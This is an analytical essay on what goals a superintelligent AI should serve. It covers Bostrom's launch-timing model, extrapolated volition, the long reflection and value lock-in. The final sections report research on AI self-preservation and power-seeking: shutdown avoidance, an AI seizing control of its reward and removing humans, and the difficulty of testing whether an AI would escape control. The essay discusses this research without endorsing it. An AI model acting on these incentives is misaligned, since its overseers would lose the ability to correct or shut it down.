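Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two percentage points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so waiting the full year is hardly worthwhile. An exact calculation puts the best wait at about eight months. This table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

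| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

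In the model, the best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If research made no progress, the best choice in the model would be to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk.

That result depends on valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as highly as a year of life next year. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, compared with about 18 for the 40 years people already have. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

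Improving the quality of life has the opposite effect. The 44% rises to 72% if life after the launch is twice as good, and to 94% if it is ten times as good. Discounting can then shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, though it would leave them with the same number of years on average. He takes the strength of this caution from studies in health economics. The next table adds these three changes one at a time.

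| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch at once |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | launch at once |
| And extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

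The middle column is fairly stable, but the last one ranges from zero to 29 years. Caution also leaves a lot of risk. In the bottom row of the middle column, the launch after 8.4 years still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

In a later version of the model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before progress slows again. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause after reaching AGI is about nine months. If developers could reach AGI sooner, the best choice would be to skip the five years of slow progress and launch 1.3 years from now. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He chose the rates for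 illustration, and nobody has measured how much safer a year of research makes a superintelligence.

Developers also wouldn't know the risk, so he added safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. In the same scenario, but with the initial risk unknown, even these weak tests move the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI and lower the average risk from 20% to 17%. The delay is longer when systems keep failing and shorter when they pass.

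### One choice under both views

Suppose a government can launch a superintelligence now, with a 20% risk that it kills everyone, or wait ten years and launch it with a 10% risk. The government asks an existing AI for advice.

If the AI serves the people alive now, it can use the timing model. Launching now gives them 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years on average. If they wait, about 22% of them die during the ten years, and the average person lives through 8.8 of those years. Waiting therefore gives them

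8.8 + 0.78 × 0.9 × 1,400 ≈ 990 years.

They gain 130 years each by launching now. At a 3% discount rate they still gain, but by less (26.0 discounted years against 24.6). Without discounting, they would lose slightly by waiting even if the ten-year wait removed the risk completely, because 22% of them would die during the wait, while launching now would kill 20% on average.

An AI that took the impersonal view would advise the government to wait, because waiting raises the chance of a long future from 80% to 90%. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come in that future, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, waiting adds 10 trillion lives on average. At 70 years each, those lives add up to about 650 times as many years as everyone alive today would lose in total by giving up 130 years each.

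The disagreement depends on whose lives count, how much success would extend life, and how likely other disasters are. People alive now gain from the immediate launch only if success gives them more than about 90 further years. Waiting ten years is better for the long future only if the chance that something else destroys humanity in that time is no more than 11%.

The most questionable assumption is the death rate. A constant rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it puts far too many deaths in the near future. Most people alive now are young enough to live for several more decades. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, while his model has 2.5% dying every year. At the actual rate, about 7.5% of present people would die in ten years instead of 22%, and waiting would give them

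9.6 + 0.925 × 0.9 × 1,400 ≈ 1,175 years.

This is more than the 1,120 years they get from launching now, so both AIs would advise waiting. Waiting also scores higher at a 3% discount rate, about 28.4 to 26.0.

The two views would still disagree about when to stop waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year. With realistic death rates, people alive now do best by waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months. If other causes of extinction add up to 0.1% a year, the chance of a long future is highest after a wait of about 29 years. In the second and third decades, each further year of research makes a long future more likely but harms present people more than it helps them.

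New medicine could justify waiting even longer to launch AGI. Bostrom says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years even without AGI, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of us would still be alive. Some readers complained that he never estimated how likely this is, although he estimated almost everything else in detail. He answered that progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He regards that possibility as another reason for any pause to come late.

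All these calculations also assume that the government can use the ten years well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move their work to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent through repeated extensions. One critic on LessWrong replied that most of these describe pauses that fail, and do not show that a successful pause would be bad. That is true, but a government has to decide whether to pause before it knows whether the pause will succeed.

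### Giving priority to the worst off

People alive now don't all have the same interests. In the example, a person with a life expectancy of five years can expect 1,120 years of life from an immediate launch but only about 175 if the government waits, because they will probably die before the launch. A healthy 20-year-old can also expect 1,120 years from launching now, but about 1,260 from waiting. Illness and poverty also make an early launch more attractive, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain.

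Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would then count for more. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average in which to wait, even though they are younger, because they die earlier.

Old people are less obviously badly off. They will die sooner, but they have already had long lives. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of medicine that would let one live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim merely because he has lived less so far. Bostrom therefore prefers to compare how long people's whole lives will be, or how much time they have left.

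Someone might reply that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it is no great benefit. On this view, young people would have the most to lose from a failed launch and old people would have little to gain from a successful one, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He adds that old people value their lives highly even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up no more than a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

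The argument from priority assumes, however, that the poor would receive the new treatments. Bostrom mentions that the countries and people who develop AGI may benefit most from it, but leaves this outside the paper's scope. If the poor had to wait decades for life extension, they would share the risk of an early launch but not its main benefit.

### Children and the survival of humanity

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper measures only how long and how well people live. Ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Any AI that served people alive now would have to take those wishes into account.

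Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandson, who has time to wait, but the grandson may prefer an earlier one so that she lives to see it. This is reasonable for relatives, but nothing similar offsets the wish that humanity should survive, since hardly anyone wants it to die out. Bostrom told Kulveit that this wish belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside. That may be a convenient way to divide the research, but present people have this wish, and satisfying it is part of serving them.

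Even a modest wish of this kind makes the best wait much longer. A commenter reran the timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit future generations. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, the best wait increased from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The wait became at least four years in every case in Bostrom's original table.

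It is hard to tell how much people would give up. One participant in the discussion thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people had happy lives until they died. Another pointed to falling birth rates and decades of inaction on climate change, and cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for current citizens, and leave large debts to later generations. This shows that people care more about themselves than about the distant future, but not that they care too little to give up a tenth of a 1,120-year life, since nobody has ever had that choice.

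### Who bears the risk

A launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone has the same expected deaths as one that is certain to kill a fifth of the population. Bostrom notes that his models allow either reading. A commenter used this to object that the simplest model would approve of killing up to 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but the commenter argued that anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 97% risk of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

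Bostrom replied that the simplest model leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He also said that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same, and that people who care about equality may object to the lottery's very unequal outcome. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they are also reasons to doubt that average life expectancy is the right thing to maximise.

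The average can also obscure an unfair distribution of benefits. Suppose a successful launch gave a tenth of the population 1,400 years and left everyone else with 40. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, so under the simplest model launching would be justified at any risk below 77%. Nine people in ten would face up to a 77% chance of immediate death for no benefit. Averaging does protect people from large risks taken for a tiny elite. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefited, the average would rise by less than five hours, and launching would be justified only at a risk below about one in 80,000.

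The models also treat death as the worst possible result. Other commenters feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. People alive now could also spend 1,400 years that way, and counting such lives as worse than death would greatly lower the acceptable risk.

### Informed consent

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objected in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. He thinks most people would be baffled if asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that their answer would not be 95%, 20% or even 1%. He concedes that requiring unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban, may be too much to ask, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before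 anyone builds superintelligence. He considers it elitist that the paper does not mention consent.

Häggström also suspects that limiting the paper to people alive now gives Bostrom some deniability. If readers find the results reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies, while others may use the same results to justify racing ahead. Bostrom does state that the paper supports no particular policy on its own. But he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without qualification, and many readers will take that as advice.

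When Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient normally makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. One can work out how a choice would affect people without saying who should make it. He also expects the decision to come from processes that are not fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to push it. These are reasons to do the calculation, but they don't give anyone permission to act on it, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

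The comparison with surgery strengthens the demand for consent, because a patient risks only their own life, while someone who launches a superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who have refused. A majority vote would not fully solve this, since the old and sick could outvote the young in one country and lose to them in another. Delay has the same problem, because a woman dying of cancer has not agreed to wait ten years. If a majority votes for a pause, she may die because of a decision she opposed.

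Still, asking people would provide information that the models lack. Life expectancy is a poor substitute for what people want if many of them would accept a shorter life to make humanity safer. An AI that served the people alive now would have to find out, and it might learn that they wanted it to wait.

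## The view that AI should serve what humanity would want after reflection

Some people want AI to serve the values humanity would reach after reflection, rather than what people think today. Most people have never considered, for example, what risk of death they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Their answers might change if they understood the odds, argued with their children or had a few years to think. Supporters of this view start from the values of living people but let those values develop. After reflection, people might care much more about the year 3000 than they do now. If so, an AI could serve both present people and the long-term future.

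### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this view comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the early AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's deeper wish, to get the diamond, his volition, and he wanted a superintelligence to work out the volition of humanity as a whole.

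The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want after four kinds of improvement:

- Knowing more. Fred would ask for box B.
- Thinking faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- Being more the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but really he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.
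- Having grown up farther together. People change each other's minds, so the AI would also predict how they would influence one another, and not just what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

Such predictions can fail because a person's future wishes may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls spread, or contradictory, which he calls muddle. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the predicted wishes to the person's present self. He thinks people should extrapolate each other only over short distances, so nobody should believe a politician who claims to know someone's real will when that person has heard the argument and still disagrees.

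### When wishes conflict

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, which Yudkowsky calls coherence. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if the AI simply multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much to win.

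Yudkowsky hopes for a good deal of agreement because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and because hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Two hostile nations each want the other to suffer, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other. The idea is appealing, but he offers no evidence of how much agreement to expect among eight billion people.

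He would also make it easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If it found no coherent wish, it should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

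Yudkowsky revised the proposal within two days, after realising that he had confused a way of choosing humanity's future with a description of a nice place to live. He decided that the procedure should only be a way of choosing. The AI would begin by working out what program humanity would want it to run, and the answer might be something entirely different. This is also why he rejected giving everyone a separate wish. People who share a procedure can vote to split up, but once they have, they can never vote to change the rules for everyone.

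A shared procedure can also produce terrible results. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice on reflection, and that the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, since this would not hurt anyone who had a vote. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. His safeguard was a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. But a judge might also stop moral progress, since people can be horrified by a future that is better than their present. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including abolitionists disgusted by interracial marriage.

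### Why the living come first

Yudkowsky would include every living human and give the programmers no more influence than anyone else. To explain why, he asks what advice you would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. You would tell them to consult all of humanity and not only themselves, and they would give you the same advice. He adds that if everyone is included, nobody has a reason to fight over the starting conditions. Humanity could later choose to include chimpanzees.

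Yudkowsky leaves people not yet born out of this group, although he values the "trillions or quadrillions or octillions" of lives that may follow ours. He does so because living people "carry the seed complexity", the love, playfulness and sense of fairness from which later human values would grow. He also thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to the living, though later generations could rethink them.

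There is also a practical reason to base the AI's goals on the wishes of people already alive. Who will exist later depends on which future is chosen, so an AI that had to satisfy future people could do so by creating people who are very easy to satisfy. It has no such influence over who is already alive.

But this protects future people only if the living turn out to care about them. The innocent minds in Yudkowsky's torture example suffer because they do not exist when the vote takes place, and the people who will live in the year 3000 do not exist then either. If reflection made people kinder, they would presumably vote to protect these future people, but if it only made them better at getting what they already want, nothing in the procedure would protect the long-term future.

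### Doing what is right or permissible

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared extrapolated volition with two moral targets. An AI aimed at one of them, moral rightness, would use its superior intelligence to find out what is morally right and then do it. Its makers would not have to decide whose minds to include or how much agreement is enough, and the AI would refuse to allow torture even if most people voted for it.

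This target gives an AI nothing to aim for if there are no moral truths, and if there are some, people may dislike them. For example, if only pleasure matters, the right act might be to take apart everything, including us, and use the material to produce as much pleasure as possible.

Bostrom therefore considered moral permissibility, under which the AI would do what humanity's extrapolated volition prefers among the acts that morality allows. People could keep their planet as long as keeping it wronged nobody. This helps only if morality leaves several options open. If we must always do what is best, then, apart from ties, only the best act is permissible, and an AI limited to permissible acts would do the same thing as one designed to do what is best.

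Bostrom also suggested a compromise. The AI could set aside the Milky Way for us and devote the rest of the accessible universe, roughly a hundred billion galaxies, to the greatest good. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, or about twelve for each person now alive, and reserving it would reduce the resources for the greatest good by about one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom was inclined to prefer this compromise even if morality strictly required us to give up our galaxy too.

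Sharing works well for galaxies because they can be divided, but it cannot settle when to launch a superintelligence, because the present population and future generations would both face the full risk of a launch and the full length of any delay.

### Leaving the reflection to humans

Whereas Yudkowsky's AI would predict where reflection leads, Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection" that people would carry out themselves. MacAskill's Forethought essay *Viatopia* (2026) describes the long reflection as a stable state in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a flourishing society would be. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) places it after humanity has made existential risk very low and before humanity makes irreversible choices about its long-term future.

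People who reflect for themselves don't have to trust an AI to tell them what they would conclude, but they need much more time, perhaps more than anyone now alive has left. In the meantime, they could still pursue new medicines and greater wealth, and would have to postpone only irreversible choices.

The value of waiting depends on how well reflection works. Suppose humanity has to choose between two visions of the future, one worth 100 and the other 10, and cannot tell which is which. Choosing now is worth 55 on average. If a century of debate raised the chance of choosing well to 80%, the choice would be worth 82, and waiting would be better as long as the risk of losing everything during that century was less than 33%. If debate raised the chance only to 55%, the choice would be worth 59.5, and an 8% risk would make waiting worse than choosing now.

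The long reflection is one version of viatopia, the state from which MacAskill hopes society can guide itself to a very good future. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows a good education will be useful, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around. He rejects designing an ideal society now, because earlier generations did so confidently and their utopias often look appalling to us. He also thinks fixing the most urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need a way to rank them.

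In the meantime, AI would protect what almost any good future requires. MacAskill's provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values and arrange debates so that better arguments win over time. An AI with this target would check whether later people could reverse each plan. It might help a government build power stations or cure malaria, but advise against a constitution that no later parliament could amend.

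Two items on the list are in tension. MacAskill wants to keep options open, but he also wants the institutions of viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Such stability is a mild kind of lock-in, and someone would have to choose which institutions deserve it. The list also doesn't settle whether to speed up AI or slow it down, one of the questions MacAskill hopes viatopia can help with, because wealth is a reason to hurry but the risk of catastrophe is a reason not to.

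In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose a more continuous kind of reflection. They want to find out the "will of humanity" using technology that helps large groups deliberate. They define this will as everyone's considered preferences, at a given time, about all possible futures, and represent it as a table with a row for each person. People born later would eventually get their own rows, so they would have a say as long as earlier decisions had left them something to decide. They leave open how to combine the rows when preferences conflict.

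### Whether reflection leads to one answer

Extrapolated volition works best when people change their minds because they learn something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI could sometimes reasonably serve people's informed preferences in such cases. But they point out that people's values also change through drift, deliberate choice and transformative experience, and the new values need not be better informed than the old ones. For example, someone may take up an art form to learn to love it.

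Suppose a woman of twenty could either enter a convent or start a business, and that twenty years later she would be glad of whichever choice she had made. Neither later self would be mistaken about the facts, so it is unclear which one represents the young woman's volition. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave the choice to her. That is sensible for one life, but if humanity's largest choices are like this too, the AI will have few coherent wishes to act on. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge and that such a program would be very difficult to write.

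Even if each person's reflection had a single result, the AI would have to combine billions of them. The usual argument for adding them up is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that the AI and every person obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, that they all have the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does. The AI's utility for an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

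*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ana rates keeping a forest at 10 and building a dam at 4, while Ben rates them at 3 and 5. With equal weights, the forest wins by 13 to 9. But utility scales have no natural unit, so multiplying both of Ben's numbers by five leaves his preferences unchanged. The dam then wins by 29 to 25. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that any comparison between people needs a further moral justification. The weight given to someone born in 2150 also needs one, since the theorem allows it to be equal to ours, tiny or zero.

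Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection to using preferences as a target. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and sometimes cannot rank two options at all. Someone choosing between a career and a family may have no hidden ranking for an AI to find. They also argue that developers already rely on something other than preferences, since the people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than saying what they want for their own lives.

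They want AI to imitate a good assistant instead, one that would explain the options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best, and would let people's values grow without manipulating them. For society as a whole, they favour many AI systems with different norms, which the people affected would negotiate, over a single system that maximises humanity's combined preferences. They argue that a single system would need to do an impossible amount of calculation, and that its makers would probably build in their own values. Their proposal avoids having to predict what everyone would want after reflection, but people not yet born cannot take part in the negotiations.

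### Who controls the procedure

Whoever runs the reflection can influence its result. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers might reasonably try another definition of humanity's wishes if the first one failed, but he would allow only about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Choosing among sixteen gives them 4 bits, and someone who secretly ran a thousand versions could pick the one they liked best and present it as the will of humanity.

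Other people would find this hard to detect. People may reject today the wishes an AI extrapolates for them, so their protests would not show that the AI had got those wishes wrong. Human debate is easier to check, but debaters will increasingly get their facts and arguments from AI, so its makers could influence them as well. Values might even become fixed without anyone intending it.

### Values frozen by feedback

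AI models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warned that this could entrench present moral mistakes. If people in a slave-owning society had trained an AI on their own approval, the AI might have helped convince their children that slavery was acceptable. As a remedy, the paper proposed "progress alignment", in which an AI learns from history how moral views improve.

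"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" uses 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 to train 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of those times. Its framework sets an AI three tasks, which are to keep up with values as they change from century to century, to predict later values from earlier ones, and to interact with simulated people whose values it also influences. In the third task, the AI scores well if these people's values move towards those of later centuries.

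The scoring assumes that later values are better. If people became crueller over a century, an AI that anticipated the change would get credit for moral progress. The stand-ins are also imperfect, because Qiu and colleagues made even the thirteenth-century models by further training Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text.

A year later, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for the feedback itself. They began with a mathematical model in which one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and tells the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines the reports and announces the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though it includes their own opinions. So they count the same evidence twice, report their increased confidence to the AI, and count it again in the next round.

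The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂), where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. Each time old evidence goes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this number is below 1, old evidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything learned later and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, the number equals 1 when both levels of trust are 0.1. If both are 0.12, the weight of old evidence grows about 38-fold in ten circuits, and if both are 0.08, it shrinks to about 1%. A large group does not necessarily exceed 1, because an AI may give each person less weight when it listens to more people.

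Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. One hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert authority, but it only summarized everyone's opinions, and the others used the summary to revise their views. On each of the four topics, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the case they describe most fully, the opinions started in two opposing camps and had converged after 200 rounds.

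The agents in the simulation converged without learning anything new about the topic. This is a serious problem for extrapolated volition, which treats agreement as a sign of what humanity really wants. An AI looking for coherent wishes might find agreement that earlier AI systems had produced. But language models instructed to trust an expert may give in much more easily than people, who also encounter views that contradict the expert's at work, from neighbours and in newspapers.

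The third part of the study used real conversations from 167,062 people who used ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts people mentioned and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured how varied these concepts were and tested whether the trend bent downward when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one.

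On the researchers' main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three updates they could study. Over the longer term, diversity fell in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that AI is freezing people's values. The study measured what people typed to a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. A new version of the chatbot might also change what people ask by answering political questions differently, even if their earlier opinions had no effect on it. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity fell and call for randomised experiments. The mathematical model is more convincing about facts than about values, because it defines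 error by comparison with a true answer, and many moral disputes may not have one.

### Aspirations with a floor

Someone who fears this kind of feedback could hold AI to a standard that does not depend on what people currently approve of. In the workshop paper "Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people's everyday preferences often defeat their stated aims. For example, people say they want honest AI but reward it for agreeing with them. In one European survey, 68% agreed that bribes or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An AI that adapted to such habits would help people arrange bribes, even though most of them would rather live in a fair society.

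Kazeev and Phan want AI to pursue competence, which means solving people's problems, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Within these limits, AI can adapt to people's different values, such as how they balance economic growth against conservation. A doctor's AI could choose its words carefully but could not exaggerate a treatment's chances of success to persuade a patient to take it, even if the patient would benefit. Kazeev and Phan contrast this with extrapolated volition, under which an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of kind lies.

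The floor would weaken the feedback between people and models, because an AI that tests its beliefs against forecasts and results has evidence that did not come from its users. Qiu and colleagues also name fact-checking as a force against lock-in. But no forecast can show how much growth to give up for conservation, so values about such trade-offs could still become locked in.

Requiring AI to be lawful could even hold back moral progress. Kazeev and Phan mainly mean that AI should not help people bribe officials, fabricate evidence or evade legitimate courts, and they do not think every statute is just. In the 1850s, however, US law required people to return escaped slaves, so an AI that refused to help anyone evade the courts would not have helped escaped slaves hide. Its makers could reply that those courts were not legitimate, but the AI would have needed moral views well ahead of its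 country's law to know this at the time.

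## The view that AI should not hold long-range goals of its own

Some people think an AI should plan only for the short term, however far in the future the people it benefits may live. They think almost any long-range goal, even a good one, gives an AI reasons to hold on to power, and that nobody can yet reliably tell which goals an AI has. They may still think it is right to care about the distant future.

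### Why longer plans make power more useful

These reasons come from an idea called instrumental convergence. In a 2012 statement that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom says that certain things make an agent more likely to reach its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. The clearest example is staying in operation because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

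How useful these things are depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose an AI can spend ten days acquiring a second computer, which will double its output from then on. Over *T* days it would do 2(*T* − 10) days' worth of work instead of *T*, so the computer is worth having only if *T* is more than 20. An AI with a one-week task has no use for it, while an AI with a one-year task gains 345 days' worth of work. This is true whether the work is curing malaria or making paperclips. Similarly, if people switch off both AIs after 30 days, the one with the one-week task has already finished, while the other loses 335 days.

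Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in 2021. In their model, an agent can shut itself down permanently or move to a state that leaves it further choices. They assumed no particular goal for the agent and considered every way of assigning any given set of values to the possible states. If the agent can end up in one of four states, including shutdown, shutting down is best in only a quarter of the assignments.

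Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a related result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that holds only if the agent is patient. Suppose being off is worth 1 a step to an agent, and a better state is worth 3 a step but takes two steps worth 0 to reach. The agent prefers to stay on if 3δ² > 1, which means its discount factor δ is above about 0.58, and prefers to shut down if δ is lower.

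### Whether an AI would act on these reasons

An agent that would find power useful need not seek it at any cost, as Thorstad's bank-robbery example suggested. Agents usually care about several things at once, and some of these can limit how far they pursue the others.

Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this. The model refused because the aim was to save lives. Its refusal is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since GPT-4o was only answering a question and had no opportunity to carry out such a plan. But it shows that developers no longer have to write an AI's goal as a crude formula and hope nothing is missing.

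Thorstad also thinks Turner's method of swapping values tells us little about real agents. Most people would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to their options doesn't make them more likely to commit a crime, because their upbringing has shaped what they value. Training shapes an AI's values too. In another example, he replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep. Either developers can solve the problem very easily by adding such states, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

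These are good objections to treating the theorems as forecasts. But the AI with the one-year task would still benefit from a second computer and be set back by an early shutdown. It will refrain from acting on these incentives only if its other values outweigh them, so its makers have to get those values right. With a one-week task, the incentives are small, and mistakes in the AI's values are less dangerous.

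### Agents that nobody can test safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, drew a strict conclusion from incentives of this kind. Their coauthors included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They were most concerned about reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to take actions that bring it reward, and their argument has four steps:

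- Developers give a very capable AI the objective of getting as much reward as possible over a long period.
- At some point, people withhold reward, perhaps because they dislike what the AI is doing.
- The AI can foresee this, so it has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it ever has the opportunity.
- Other long-term planning agents have a similar incentive, because people can get in the way of any long plan.

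An AI that plans further ahead can have more to gain from taking control of its reward. Suppose an AI can earn one point a day, but its operators withhold the point one day in ten. It would lose less than one point over a week, but about 365 over ten years. If taking control of the reward required effort worth 50 points, only an AI with the ten-year plan would gain from doing so.

People usually deal with a possible fault by testing for it. Engineers can test a car's brakes on an empty track, where a failure hurts nobody. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen worked, asks how anyone could find out, without giving an AI the chance to escape human control, whether it would try. A test that offers a real chance is dangerous, but good behaviour in a test that offers a fake one may not tell us much about what the AI would do with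 a real one.

Cohen and colleagues therefore proposed that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. It is hard to say which agents are "sufficiently capable". An AI that manages a pension for forty years plans far ahead, but it is probably harmless if it can only choose between a few funds. A broad rule would forbid it, while a narrow one might miss an agent that plans only a year ahead but can do a great deal in that time.

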